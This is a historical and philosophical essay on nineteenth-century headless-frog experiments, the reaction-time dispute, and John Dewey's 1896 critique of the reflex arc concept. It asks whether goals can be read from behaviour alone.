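# Reading goals from behaviour: Dewey's critique of the reflex arc and the debate over goal-directedness

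## The reflex arc and the headless frog, 1833–1890

Goal-directed behaviour is organised to bring about or maintain some result, as when a cat waits at a mouse hole or a man walks to the shop for milk. Teleology means describing or explaining something by the end it serves. Scientists and philosophers have disagreed for more than 150 years about what makes such a description true. Some hold that behaviour is enough. On their view, if a creature keeps reaching the same result whatever obstacles it meets, that result is its goal. Others object that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so nobody can tell whether a system has a goal without knowing its internal mechanism, the parts and processes that produce the behaviour.

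The American philosopher John Dewey entered this dispute in 1896 with a paper against the reflex arc. A reflex arc is the path from a sense organ through a nerve centre to a muscle, and many physiologists and psychologists of the time treated it as the basic unit of all action. By then they had argued for some forty years over whether the arc could explain the behaviour of headless frogs, and Dewey had himself drawn on the frog experiments in 1886. These experiments made the question about behaviour and mechanism unusually clear, because the experimenter knew, at least roughly, which part of the mechanism he had removed.

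### From Whytt to Hall

The idea of the reflex is older than the word. René Descartes noticed that our eyes shut when a friend thrusts a hand at them in fun, although we know he means no harm and would rather keep them open. Clarac (2005), in *The History of Reflexes Part 1*, quotes his explanation that the body's machinery closes the eyelids without the soul taking part. Descartes thought animals were entirely machines of this kind. In the 1730s the French doctor Jean Astruc compared such movements to light reflecting off a mirror, which gave the reflex its name.

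Robert Whytt, an Edinburgh physician, showed in the mid-eighteenth century that these movements depend on the spinal cord. A headless frog still flexed when he stimulated it, but it went limp and reacted to nothing after he ran a fine needle down the spinal canal and destroyed the cord. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) groups Whytt with the founders of the mechanical account, with a caveat in a note. *The Soul of the Frog for a Postmodern Age* (Miller, 2024) instead treats him as the leading animist of his day, someone who explained bodily movement by a soul, and the passages it quotes support this. Whytt wrote that all animal motions, including involuntary ones, are in some way owing to the mind, so he did not regard the cord as a machine.

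By 1821 Charles Bell and François Magendie had shown that each spinal nerve joins the cord by two roots, and that the hind root carries sensory messages in while the front root carries motor commands out. In his 1870 address *Has a Frog a Soul*, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley describes the demonstration on a frog's leg. If the hind root is cut, pinching the foot has no effect. If only the front root is cut, the frog gives signs of great pain but the leg stays still. If the grey matter of the cord where the two roots meet is destroyed, there is neither movement nor sign of pain. But if the cord is cut across above that point, the leg jerks away from the pinch exactly as before, while the front of the animal does not react. The segment of cord below the cut is evidently enough to turn an irritation of the skin into a withdrawal of the foot.

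The English physician Marshall Hall had made a general theory of this in 1833. He held that reflexes belong to the spinal cord and mental processes to the structures above it, and that the reflex property of the nerves is, in words Clarac quotes, "independent of sensation and volition". He limited this claim to one of four kinds of muscular action, the others being voluntary, respiratory and involuntary. He knew that a headless frog will wipe acid off its skin, and he took this as evidence that wiping is mechanical.

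### Pflüger's test

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published an experiment that made Hall's reading harder to keep. Laboratory manuals repeated it for decades, and Klein gives the usual form:

1. Remove the frog's head, as Pflüger did, or destroy the brain with a blunt needle ("pithing"), leaving the spinal cord in place. Hang the frog from a hook and touch its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid.
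2. Note which foot the frog uses to wipe the acid away.
3. Rinse the frog and wait five minutes.
4. Amputate that foot and apply the acid to the thigh again.

The frog now typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs the thigh against some surface within reach. Miller describes a version with the acid on the flank and the whole leg removed, in which the frog first moves the stump, to no effect, and only then bends the other leg across its body. The English critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes repeated the test many times and reported in 1860 that the frog does not always use the other leg. Sometimes it bends the irritated leg harder and leans its body over, so that the sore spot rubs against the flank. Lewes compared it to a child who rubs a tickled cheek on his shoulder when someone is holding his hands.

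If the first wipe is a fixed arc from a patch of skin to one foot, amputating the foot should leave the arc firing and the stump waving. The stump does wave, but Hall's theory had no obvious place for what the frog does next. Later writers call this plasticity, meaning reaching the same result by different means or from different starting points, and they have used it more than almost any other feature of behaviour as evidence of purpose.

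Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, went further in 1869. His frogs swam up to breathe when he released them under water. When he put an inverted jar full of water in the way, a frog would swim to the top of the jar, find no air, swim back down and out under the rim, and then rise to the surface. This looks like persistence, in which an animal resumes its course towards a result after something diverts it. Goltz also irritated the hind legs of frogs that had lost their cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. They hopped towards the light of a window and went round a barrier in between. When he moved the barrier to block that path, they found another.

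"Headless", however, referred to several different operations. Lewes at first did not say which parts of the brain he had destroyed, and physiologists took some time to work out which abilities went with which part. The table combines results from Huxley's address, those of Lewes and William Rutherford as Klein reports them, and a few from Huxley's later and longer essay, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). The medulla is the lowest part of the brain, where it joins the cord. The cerebellum lies above it, then the optic lobes, then the hemispheres.

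| Still joined to the trunk | What the frog does | What it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Withdraws from acid and wipes it off, with the other foot if need be | Breathe, or turn over when laid on its back |
| Cord and medulla | Breathes, turns over, pushes away pincers | Hop or crawl away |
| Cord, medulla and cerebellum | Jumps and swims when something touches it | Keep its balance in difficult positions |
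| Everything except the hemispheres | Climbs over the edge of a slowly turning hand without falling, jumps round a book standing between it and the light | Feed itself, or move without a stimulus |

Rutherford's result, published in 1871, matters most for the argument. He cut the cord below the medulla, disconnecting it from the whole brain, and the frog still found another way to wipe off the acid after losing its preferred foot. In the version in Huxley's 1874 essay, the cord is cut even lower, across the middle of the back, and the limb is held instead of amputated. After a while the frog rubs with the other leg. A length of spinal cord is therefore enough for the frog to switch means. Goltz's jar experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Klein and Miller both describe his swimming frogs as having no brain, but if Huxley was right that a frog needs at least the hindmost part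 of the brain to swim, the cord probably did not produce the detour alone.

### Lotze's objection

The German philosopher and psychologist Hermann Lotze published the first serious reply to Pflüger in the same year. He argued that while the frog still had a mind, it had spent its life brushing irritants off its skin and had learned to associate particular irritations with the movements that relieve them. Repetition had fixed these associations in the spinal cord, which produced the movements mechanically after the operation. On his account, the movements look intelligent because intelligence originally helped form them. Lotze also pointed out that the headless frog's repertoire, though complex, is small.

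Pflüger's defenders had a good answer, which was that a brainless frog can make movements it can hardly have practised. The best example comes from their opponent, Huxley. He describes an experimenter drawing out one leg of a brainless frog at a right angle to its body and touching it with acid. The frog gradually raises the other leg into the same odd position until it can rub the spot. Huxley calls this "an entirely new case" for the spinal cord. Miller makes a similar point about Pflüger's original test, noting that a frog with two sound legs would seldom have needed to reach across its body.

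This is strong evidence against a store of memorised movements. It is much weaker evidence against a more general mechanism, such as wiring that fits a leg movement to the location of the irritated spot. Such wiring, inherited or learned, would still be mechanical, but it would handle postures that the frog had never been in. Nobody could tell from the wiping alone whether the cord contained it. So Lotze's explanation fails in its original form, but that does not show that Pflüger was right.

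### Lewes's dilemma

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord is itself an organ of consciousness. He accepted that a kitten with a divided cord has two souls, one in front that cries and bites and one behind that feels and wills. Lewes, his chief ally in Britain, tried to strengthen the argument by first asking what would count as evidence. In 1858 he named two signs of sensation and volition: spontaneity, meaning action prompted from within, and choice. He later dropped spontaneity and relied on the choice of means to an end.

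He then argued that it hardly matters which sign of sensation and will his opponents prefer. If they proposed an observable feature of behaviour, Lewes was confident that he could produce it in a headless frog, which would then have sensation and will on the same evidence as an intact one. If they refused to accept any behavioural mark, the behaviour of intact frogs and other people would give no ground for crediting them with sensation and will. Klein calls this the mechanist's dilemma. Lewes slightly overstated the second alternative by saying that intact animals *are* then unconscious machines. It follows only that their behaviour is no evidence that they are anything else.

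In one experiment, Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and let the animal recover. When he put acid on its front half, it crawled away on its forelegs and dragged its hind legs, which seemed paralysed. When he put acid on its rear half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the forelegs lay still. Lewes argued that if stillness proves the hind legs have lost their will, it proves the same of the forelegs, which are still connected to the brain. He preferred to say that each segment has a will of its own.

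The dilemma depends on the claim that the headless frog shows every candidate mark, but it does not show spontaneity. A frog without its hemispheres sits where the experimenter puts it and, according to Huxley's essay, will starve sooner than feed itself. Anyone who takes spontaneity as the mark can therefore admit the intact frog and exclude the mutilated one. Lewes saw the difficulty. He replied that we call an act spontaneous when its stimulus is internal or hard to identify, and that we do not do even this consistently. In his example, a dog's wag at its master counts as spontaneous, though the master is standing in front of it, while the same wag counts as reflex when it follows a cut through the cord and a tickle on the belly. This shows that the line is blurred, but not that there is no difference between an animal that goes looking for food and one that starves beside it. The dilemma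 holds if the mark is choice of means, but it is less secure than Lewes thought if any mark is allowed.

### Huxley's automata

Huxley accepted the experiments and was willing to take the alternative that Lewes had meant as a threat. In his 1870 address he imagined a frog cut in two between the medulla and the rest of the brain, with the head sent a hundred miles one way and the trunk a hundred miles the other. Each part still acts purposively. If the soul is in only one part, the other acts purposively without a soul. If it is in both, it either stretches over two hundred miles or divides, and Huxley could not see how such a soul differed from matter. He called the question of whether the frog is conscious "a totally insoluble problem".

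Four years later Huxley was less reserved. He wrote that a whole and reasoning frog could do nothing more purposive than this frog does when it brings its second leg across to rub off the acid, and in the same sentence that this frog "is not acting from purpose". The two statements are consistent if we distinguish purpose, will and consciousness, which the disputants tended to conflate. The purpose Huxley granted is a feature of the behaviour, in that the movements fit together so as to get the acid off. To attribute will to the frog is to claim that it moves because it wants the acid off. To attribute consciousness is to claim that it feels something, whether or not the feeling has any effect. Pflüger and Lewes inferred will and feeling from purpose, though Lewes spoke of "sensation" and "volition" and thought "consciousness" a confused term. Huxley agreed that the movements were purposive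 but refused to infer either will or feeling from them.

Huxley denied that the spinal cord feels, and he based this on people with spinal injuries. A man with a broken back will draw up his legs when someone tickles his feet, yet he feels nothing and cannot move them at will. Huxley argued that what is true of a man's cord is probably true of a frog's. Klein sets out two answers Lewes gave to this kind of argument. First, breathing stops when the medulla is destroyed, but nobody concludes that the medulla alone is the organ of breathing, since breathing also needs lungs and blood. Second, the injured man can report only what reaches his brain, so his report is no evidence about what the cord might feel by itself. Huxley had already conceded the second point. He wrote that nobody could drive a believer in spinal consciousness from his position "by logic", but that nobody could prove the position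 either, and he proposed to treat what never appears as if it did not exist.

Huxley's conclusions about the will went far beyond his evidence from frogs. He held that a frog walks, hops and swims as well without consciousness as with it, so he saw no reason to think that consciousness causes movement even in an intact animal. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which has no influence on the machinery. He extended this view, now known as epiphenomenalism, to human beings, whom he called "conscious automata". His own observations do not quite support the premise. A frog without its hemispheres performs much worse than an intact one, as its failure to eat shows, so the hemispheres do affect behaviour. Huxley could answer that the nerve tissue makes the difference and the consciousness has no effect. But then no operation on a frog could count for or against him, because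 removing the tissue also removes any consciousness that goes with it.

### How the dispute ended

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, explained the deadlock in 1879 and again in his *Principles of Psychology* of 1890. Both sides assumed continuity, meaning that the spinal cord and the hemispheres work on the same principles. Huxley argued that since the cord acts intelligently without consciousness, the intelligence of the hemispheres may be just as mechanical, even though they are conscious. Pflüger and Lewes started from the hemispheres, whose intelligence they attributed to a consciousness that we know to be there, and concluded that the cord must have a dimmer consciousness of its own. James wrote that one can "level up or level down", and that such arguments "can eat each other up to all eternity". A cleverer feat by a headless frog would not have settled the dispute,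 since each side would have counted it as evidence for its own view.

James did take a side, though on other grounds. His criterion for the presence of mind was the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them, and he argued that consciousness must have effects because it is useful. By the end of the century, however, most physiologists sided with Pflüger's opponents, and Klein points out that no experiment had led them to do so. Experiments did settle which cut abolishes which ability. Agreement took decades to form, but it came easily once physiologists had results that others could repeat. The question about consciousness was not settled this way. In 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon gave students directions for Pflüger's test and then simply told them that purposive movements need not be intended. He thought the cord probably repeats movements the animal developed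 through experience while intact. This was Lotze's theory, and Cannon did not mention the old reply to it.

Klein argues that physiologists adopted a convention of no longer asking for a behavioural mark of conscious control, which left them free to trace every movement from stimulus to response. The convention became established because the research that followed was fruitful, from Ivan Pavlov's work to that of B. F. Skinner, who wrote his 1930 dissertation on extending the reflex to all behaviour. This is persuasive as history. Klein also holds that no experiment could have decided the matter directly. The historical record supports this claim less well, since half a century without a decisive experiment does not show that none is possible. Huxley's position supports it better, because it allows consciousness no effects for an experiment to detect.

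The convention concerned will and consciousness. Nobody disputed that the frog's wiping was purposive in the plainer sense; Huxley called it that, and so in effect did Cannon. But if no will organises the movements towards getting rid of the acid, something else must, and the mechanists' answer was more reflex machinery. James summarised their programme by asking why, if the cord is a machine with few reflexes, we should not say that the hemispheres are a machine with many. The frog experiments had raised the question of whether any number of arcs, each running from a stimulus to a response, adds up to an act with an end, and nobody had answered it.

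## Dewey's argument against the reflex arc, 1896

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey responded to the question of whether reflex arcs can add up to an act with an end by arguing that psychologists were starting from the wrong unit. He thought that the whole act, which he called a coordination, comes first. Stimulus and response are parts that we mark off within it, and we can do so only by asking what each contributes to some end. For example, looking at a cup in order to pick it up is a coordination that includes both the movements of the eyes and the sight of the cup.

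Dewey complained that the reflex arc had not moved far enough from the psychology it replaced. Psychologists still described a sensory stimulus, then a central activity standing for an idea, then a motor discharge standing for the act, and they treated these as three separate existences. In his view this preserved the division between soul and body that he traced to Plato, with the idea purely mental, the movement purely physical, and sensation on the border between them. Anyone who divides the act this way then needs something to join the parts. Dewey saw two candidates, a soul from outside experience and "mechanical push and pull", which roughly match the two sides in the frog dispute, though he does not mention it here. He thought psychologists had created the problem themselves by separating the parts.

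His argument has seven steps, and a reader can ask of each what would count against it.

1. Before any stimulus there is already an act under way, and this act helps to determine what the stimulus is. The claim fails if a noise affects people in the same way whatever they are doing when they hear it.
2. One act sets off another because both belong to a larger coordination, in which each guides the other. The claim fails if seeing a thing merely triggers a reach and has no influence on it afterwards.
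3. The experience that follows a movement is the earlier experience in an altered form. The claim fails if two separate experiences, linked only because they occurred together, would explain the same learning.
4. A purely physical description of what happens contains no stimuli or responses, and neither does a description purely in terms of what the person feels. The claim fails if someone can find them there without mentioning an end.
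5. "Stimulus" and "response" are therefore names for the parts that events play in reaching or maintaining an end. This follows only if there is no other way to draw the distinction.
6. Nobody experiences a bare sensation followed by a bare movement while an act runs smoothly. Sensation and movement come apart when something interrupts the act and the person has to work out how to finish it. The claim fails if people notice sensations as such when nothing is in doubt.
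7. Reflex theorists take the order they find in a finished habit and read it back into the process of forming or repairing one. The charge fails if that order was there from the beginning.

### The child and the candle

William James had used a baby and a candle to show how reflexes could account for learning. In his account, a baby who sees a flame for the first time reaches for it because babies of a certain age have a reflex tendency to grasp. The flame burns the fingers, and a second reflex pulls the hand back. With only these two reflexes, the baby would burn itself every time. James therefore added a role for the brain's hemispheres, which keep traces of the sight of the flame, the reach, the burn and the withdrawal, linked in that order. The next time the baby sees a flame, the sight still excites the grasping reflex, but it also revives the other traces in quick succession. If these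 are strong enough, the last one triggers the withdrawal and the hand stops before it reaches the flame. James compared the hemispheres to a telephone switchboard because they only connect old sensations to old movements in new pairs.

Dewey accepted "light, then grasping; burn, then withdrawal" as a rough practical description of the episode, but he denied that it was good psychology and went through the same events again.

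The child begins by looking, not with a sensation of light, and the movements of its body, head and eye muscles determine the quality of what it sees. Seeing then leads to reaching because the child has so often done the two together that they have become parts of one larger act. Sight has to restrain the reaching as well as start it, since otherwise the arm would go out "for anything or nothing" and not for this particular object. The reaching also controls the seeing, because the child must keep its eyes on the candle for the arm to do its work. If the eyes wander, the arm takes up another task. Dewey calls the result "seeing-for-reaching", in which the seeing continues throughout the reach and serves it, rather than giving way to a movement.

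The burn completes this act. According to Dewey, the child can learn to avoid the flame only because the pain enters the same course of experience as the looking and the reaching. Afterwards the child sees the light as meaning pain on contact. Dewey writes that the response "is not merely to the stimulus; it is into it", meaning that the response changes what the light is for the child rather than just following the light and leaving it as it was.

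Anyone can check the claim about mutual guidance by reaching for a cup and looking away while someone else moves it. The claim about learning is harder to check, because James's account also predicts that the child's hand will stop short of the flame, since his four linked traces include the feeling of the arm going out. James took these traces to be separate items connected by occurring together, while Dewey saw a single experience that changes. Dewey offers no observation that would tell the two accounts apart. His account also begins after the coordination has formed, with a child who has already practised seeing and grasping together, whereas James's baby has never seen a candle and reaches because of a reflex.

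### The sudden noise

Dewey took his second example from James Mark Baldwin of Princeton, co-editor of *The Psychological Review*, which published Dewey's criticism. Baldwin had divided a fright into three elements: a loud, unexpected sound, attention involuntarily drawn to it, and a muscular reaction such as running away. Dewey's first objection was that this leaves out what the person was doing beforehand. A noise is a different experience for someone reading a book, someone hunting, and someone keeping watch in a dark place on a lonely night. If the earlier activity changes what the noise is, an account of the fright should start with that activity rather than with the noise.

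This much is convincing, but Dewey also held that a sound can enter consciousness only if hearing was already playing some part in the earlier act, so that the sound has "one foot over the threshold". He pointed to people like Archimedes, who can be so absorbed that they hear nothing. He also argued that ears evolved for the advantage of the whole animal and so must work closely with its eyes and limbs, which makes it impossible for the ear to be wholly idle while the eye is busy. Cases of absorption show that an activity can keep a sound out, but not that hearing was already involved in the earlier act whenever a sound gets in. The point about evolution makes a connection between ear and eye likely without showing that it is always active.

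Dewey's second objection was that hearing is something we do. It takes a certain posture of the head and tension in the muscles of the ear. He concluded that Baldwin had "inverted the real order" of sound and attention, because a person must respond with the ear and the head before there is a conscious sound to run from. He applied this only to sound as a conscious experience, and agreed that sound as a physical event or a shock to the nerves comes first.

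The running, too, is part of the same act, not a separate one added at the end. The runner must keep the sound in mind as that of a robber or a wild beast, or nothing would sustain or direct the running. The runner runs "to change the sound, to get rid of it". Dewey called this pattern "a circuit, not an arc or broken segment of a circle".

An arc ends at the muscle, and the next one begins only after a new push from the environment or a spontaneous change inside the organism. Behaviour then becomes what Dewey called "a series of jerks". In a circuit, the movement changes what the person senses, and the changed sensation continues to control the movement. Baldwin had already described such a circular pattern, but only for imitation, in which a child acts to repeat an experience. Dewey claimed that all reactions are circular, and that imitation is the special case in which the experience stays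 much the same. His circuit has the structure of what engineers later called a feedback loop, though he did not specify a target or a way to measure the distance from it.

### The reaction-time dispute

While Dewey was writing, psychologists were arguing about a laboratory version of Baldwin's example, the reaction-time experiment. The subject waits for a signal, such as a click, and presses a key as soon as it comes. This looks like a reflex arc in its simplest form, with the click as stimulus and the press as response, so it is a hard case for anyone who thinks that stimulus and response are only roles within a larger act.

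In 1886–87 Ludwig Lange, who worked in Wilhelm Wundt's institute in Leipzig, found that a subject's reaction time depends on what he attends to. Lange called the reaction "sensorial" if the subject attended to the signal and "muscular" if he attended to the movement he was about to make. In his three practised subjects, sensorial reactions to a sound took 223 to 230 milliseconds and muscular reactions took 123 to 137. Titchener, a psychologist at Cornell, defended this result in *Simple Reactions* (1895). He set out ten bodies of evidence, counted six in favour and four more or less against, and found reasons to discount the four. But he also reported that seven participants in his own study of reactions to light could not react consistently and that he had not used their results. He decided that the difference was real but that only people with a certain disposition (*Anlage*) would show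 it.

Baldwin, in *The 'Type-Theory' of Reaction* (1896), thought this was circular, because a laboratory could prove anything if it excluded everyone who failed to show the effect. He tried instead to explain the exceptions. He argued that people differ, largely because of habit and education, in which kind of attention comes easily to them, and that they react faster when they can use it. His best case was a musician, F, who found it almost impossible to attend to his hand but could concentrate on sounds better than anyone else in the laboratory. F reacted 40 thousandths of a second faster when he attended to the sound than when he attended to his hand, the opposite of Lange's result.

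Two of Dewey's colleagues at Chicago, James Rowland Angell and Addison Moore, had meanwhile been running their own experiments on themselves and their assistant, J. J. Jegi, which they reported in *Studies from the Psychological Laboratory of the University of Chicago* (1896). The signal was either a sound, usually through a telephone, or the movement of a black screen with a white centre. The subject responded by pressing down a finger or a toe, or by parting his lips. In each arrangement he attended to the signal in some trials and to his own movement in others, and the experimenters divided every working period between the two kinds of trial. The next table gives average times, in thousandths of a second, for finger reactions to a sound, from the first third of the trials to the last.

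| Subject | Attending to the sound | Attending to the hand | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell | 195 → 133 | 149 → 127 | 46 → 6 |
| Moore | 163 → 132 | 178 → 134 | 15 → 2 |
| Jegi | 185 → 173 | 169 → 159 | 16 → 14 |

At first Angell and Jegi were faster when they attended to the hand, as Lange would have predicted, and Moore was faster when he attended to the sound, as Baldwin's theory allowed. With practice both ways of reacting became quicker and the gap between them shrank. There were 18 comparisons, covering three subjects, two kinds of signal and three kinds of movement. On the published averages, the gap narrowed in 16, stayed the same in one, and widened in one, Angell's finger reactions to light, from 13 to 23 thousandths of a second. Angell and Moore also thought that, after enough practice, attending to the movement probably becomes slightly faster for everyone. In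 the last third of his trials with sound, Moore was still two thousandths of a second slower on average when he attended to the movement, though he and Angell say he was faster that way by the very end.

Angell and Moore's interpretation interested Dewey, who cited it in a footnote to his account of the candle. They asked what keeps the subject listening. He is listening specifically for a click that means "press", so his hand's readiness to press keeps him listening just as much as the click makes his hand move. The ear and the hand each provide both stimulus and response to the other, and the subject "reacts as much with his ear as he does with his hand". We call the press the response because we mistake it for the whole act, which is coordinating the ear and the hand.

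Angell and Moore explained the reaction times by habit. People attend to whichever part of the act is not yet habitual, so a person unused to the sound attends to the ear and a person unused to the movement attends to the hand. Forcing attention onto the part that already runs smoothly disrupts a working habit and slows the reaction. As practice makes both parts habitual, less attention is needed and the two times converge. Angell and Moore added that at this stage any special effort to concentrate on the ear or the hand made reactions slower and less regular, which fits the explanation well.

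The experiments had only three subjects, all of whom knew what was at issue. Even so, the results count against the idea that reactions are always slower when people attend to the signal than when they attend to the movement, let alone slower by a fixed amount. They are much weaker evidence that stimulus and response are only roles within an act. Baldwin's theory needs no new account of what a stimulus is, yet Angell himself had written to him in November 1895 that the experiments seemed to support Baldwin's general principle entirely, with minor modifications. Titchener could also appeal to practice. When James McKeen Cattell, another American psychologist, found no difference between his own two times, Titchener suggested that Cattell had practised so much that he was reacting automatically. The case for the new reading therefore depends more on the analysis of what a listener is doing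 than on the reaction times.

### Describing the process without mentioning an end

Dewey's examples of the candle and the noise show at most that stimulus and response are closely connected. He needed a further argument to show that the distinction between them depends on an end, and he based it on what a strict description of the process would contain.

In purely physical terms, a reflex begins when something excites a nerve ending. A change travels along the nerve, another change occurs in the nerve centre, and further changes travel outwards until a muscle contracts. All of this is motion, in the sensory nerve as much as in the muscle. Dewey calls it "one uninterrupted, continuous redistribution of mass in motion" and compares it to the burning of a log, the falling of a house or the movement of the wind. A burning log has earlier and later states, but nothing in it is a stimulus or a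 response. The same is true of the nerves and muscles if we describe them only physically.

To describe only what a person experiences when he pulls his hand away from a candle, Dewey uses *v* for what the person sees, *h* for the heat and *m* for the feeling in the muscles as the hand withdraws. He writes the whole experience as *vhm–vhm–vhm′*, where *m′* is how things feel once the hand is away. The movement appears as one more sensation. The reflex arc, with a sensation at one end and a movement at the other, mixes this mental description, which contains only sensations, with the physical description, which contains only motions. Dewey concluded that the reflex arc belongs properly to neither physiology nor psychology.

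A physiologist of the time could have replied that the difference Bell and Magendie found between the two nerve roots is physical and can be discovered without reference to an end. This difference gives "sensory" and "motor" a meaning that they could not have in a burning log. But it does not fully restore "stimulus", because many impulses are travelling inwards at any moment, from the skin, the eyes, the ears and the muscles themselves, and the anatomical difference does not identify which of them is the stimulus to a particular act. The physiologist could try defining the stimulus as the impulse without which the movement would not have happened. Dewey does not consider this definition, and several impulses would often meet it, including those that keep the animal upright.

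### Settled habits and interrupted acts

Dewey proposed that stimulus and response are "distinctions of function, or part played, with reference to reaching or maintaining an end", and in this sense are teleological. He then described two situations in which people use the words and said that much of the confusion came from treating the two as the same.

Dewey describes one situation in which the means to an end are already organised. For a hen, the touch of eggs is a stimulus to sit, the sight of corn to peck, and the touch of the floor to walk. The hen does not notice these as stimuli. One act follows another in an order that suits some end, such as reproduction or getting to a particular place, and this order is all we mean when we call one act the stimulus and the next the response. Without reference to the end, we can say only that one came before the other. Dewey says we could describe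 a plant's growth towards producing seed in the same way, or the circulation of the blood, or the workings of a self-binding reaper, a machine that cuts grain and ties it into sheaves. In a footnote he leaves open how far the ends are real in any of these cases. Even in this situation, the stimulus to the next act is itself an act, involving both sensing and movement, and never a bare sensation.

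In the other situation the order has broken down. Dewey returns to the child, who by now has reached for several bright lights. Some were good to play with, one led to something to eat, and some burned. When another bright light appears, the child starts to reach and starts to hold back. It does not know what to do because it does not know what it is looking at, and for Dewey these are the same problem. The child's question is "What sort of a bright light have we here?" It now examines the light's quality for the first time, because nothing depended on that before. In Dewey's description, the checked reaching acts back on the seeing and sustains it until the child has settled what kind of light it is. The child then also knows what to do, so the stimulus and the response, both of which it had to find, are complete at the same moment.

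It follows that no event is a stimulus or a response by nature. While the child hesitates, its tendencies to reach and to withdraw pose the problem, so they count as the sensation. A moment later, seeing the flame counts as the sensation instead. The response may be holding the eyes steady on the flame at one point and drawing back the arm at another. Dewey noticed that psychologists already made such switches without comment. They treated a movement of the arm as motion until they needed to know how the arm was moving, and then they called the same event a "muscular sensation".

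Dewey's colleague George Herbert Mead developed this side of the argument in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines* (1900), though he admits that he may be taking the doctrine further than Dewey had. He describes a child's finger moving hesitantly towards a flame. The movement expresses the tendencies to grasp and to withdraw, but it is also something new, "a hypothesis tested with fear and trembling". Until now the child has known only things to play with and things to get away from. If the hypothesis works, the child will discover a third kind, a hot thing that can be handled with care. Mead says the child cannot be aiming at this result because it has no idea yet of handling something hot. The need to satisfy both tendencies at once gives its behaviour direction. This matters to the dispute over goals because the behaviour has a clear direction even though the child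 could not have represented the outcome beforehand.

Mead also corrects the impression Dewey gives that doubt at once makes us aware of bare sensations. When we are unsure whether a man we meet is an acquaintance, we are torn between greeting him and walking past, but we look harder at him rather than at once becoming aware of patches of colour. On Mead's account, doubt first makes us study the object, and we turn to our own experience only if we cannot settle the question with the categories we have and need a new one. This makes the claim about sensation more plausible but also narrower, because most hesitation would then end before any bare sensation appeared.

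Pflüger's frog fits neither situation neatly. While it has both feet, its wiping is a settled coordination like the hen's pecking. Its switch to the other foot after the amputation looks more like the child's search for the right response. But Dewey defined the second situation by doubt and attention, and nobody could say whether a spinal cord has either.

### The historical fallacy

Dewey uses the two situations to diagnose the mistake, which he calls the psychological or historical fallacy. People commit it when they treat something that is true only of a finished result as if it had also been true of the process that led there. He argues that if the result had already existed, the process would have been unnecessary.

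In a settled habit, one can distinguish the stimulus and the response as steps in a fixed order. The reflex arc theorist commits the fallacy by using this order to describe a person who faces a sensation and must produce a movement, because a person is in that position only when the fixed order is missing. In the candle example, an onlooker who knows the outcome can say that a dangerous light caused the child to draw back. But while the child was hesitating, it saw only a light that might be dangerous, and drawing back was part of how it settled whether the light was dangerous.

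Dewey accuses "the reflex arc theory" in general of this mistake, but the charge does not apply to everyone who used the term. It applies to Baldwin, who identified the stimulus with "the receiving consciousness" and so put a finished conscious experience, the hearing of an alarming sound, at the start of the process that produces it. The charge is harder to apply to James, whose scheme begins with an image on the retina and a current in a nerve. These are physical events, and they occur before the child has decided anything. Dewey can object that nothing physical marks this current as the stimulus, but that objection comes from his argument about description, and a theorist can accept it without having mistaken a result for the start of the process that produced it.

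## Whether Dewey's ends belong to the organism or to the description

If stimulus and response are roles in reaching an end, it matters where the end comes from. It might be something in the animal that steers its movements and that an observer discovers, or the observer might supply it as a way of grouping movements that would happen anyway. Dewey took the first view in 1886. Ten years later, he declined to choose between the two in a footnote to the reflex arc paper.

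### The frog in 1886

In *Soul and Body* (1886), Dewey tried to show that physiology supports belief in a soul. Physiologists distinguished nerve fibres, which carry excitation, from nerve cells, which receive it and regulate where it goes next, and some concluded that only the cells, or only certain cells in the brain, have anything to do with the mind. Dewey thought the two differed only in degree. He compared a fibre to a trail of gunpowder and a cell to the magazine at the end of it, where the explosion is bigger but the chemistry is the same. He concluded that if the mind has a natural connection with any part of the nervous system, it has the same kind of connection with every part, including the spinal cord.

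He then argued that every nervous action combines excitation with an inhibition that holds some energy back. An animal with excitation alone would react to everything until it was exhausted, whereas a healthy animal uses its energy when that benefits it. Dewey took this balance as a sign that something directs the process towards an end. For the simplest case, he quoted a passage by Wundt on headless frogs. Wundt described the familiar change of leg after an amputation, as well as frogs with broken thighs that still accurately touched a burned spot on their backs with the feet of the broken limbs.

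Dewey concluded that the mind is present in the nerves and directs them. He assumed that in matter, each event simply follows from the one before it by law. He held that the frog's act is instead determined "by the necessary end", so something other than matter must be involved.

This inference goes directly from behaviour to mind, and its weak point is the claim about what came before the behaviour. When the frog changes legs, the acid is still on its skin and the stump has just waved without reaching it, and both are antecedents of the change. Wundt's frogs show that the movements suit the circumstances, but the circumstances could have produced the movements.

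A materialist could reply to Dewey that matter itself acts for ends. Dewey thought this gave up what anyone means by matter, and he pointed to German materialists who ended up attributing love and hate to atoms. A materialist could instead say that helpful movements arose by accident and natural selection preserved them. Dewey answered that nature must then be constructed so that it produces purposive action, which makes purpose, and with it intelligence, a feature of nature as a whole. This does not follow, because a process can produce movements that serve an end without aiming to produce them.

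In one passage closer to the 1896 paper, Dewey held that nerve centres acquire their functions through use, and that the soul trains the body until reflexes run by themselves. He complained that the materialist looks at the body after the soul has finished this work and gives the body the credit. Lotze had similarly appealed to practice to explain the headless frog's behaviour without placing a mind in its spinal cord. Dewey's complaint also has the form of the historical fallacy, since he accuses the materialist of mistaking a finished organisation for the process that formed it. He still made this complaint in 1896, but no longer appealed to the soul.

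### What the footnote concedes

The contrast between ends and mere antecedents reappears in the reflex arc paper in almost the same words. Dewey had used it in 1886 to separate mind from matter, but here he uses it to separate two ways of looking at a single series of events, such as a hen's pecking or the workings of a reaper. In a footnote he leaves open whether the ends are real, because "real or unreal, my point holds equally well". He says that we speak of stimulus and response only when we regard the acts "as if they were adapted to reach some end".

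As background to the change, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* reports that Dewey said James's *Principles*, with its biological conception of mind, gave his thinking "a new direction and quality", and that he broke with the idealism of his youth during his years in Chicago. But he may also have had a simpler reason for the footnote, since his point was about what two words mean and he could make it without deciding whether hens have purposes.

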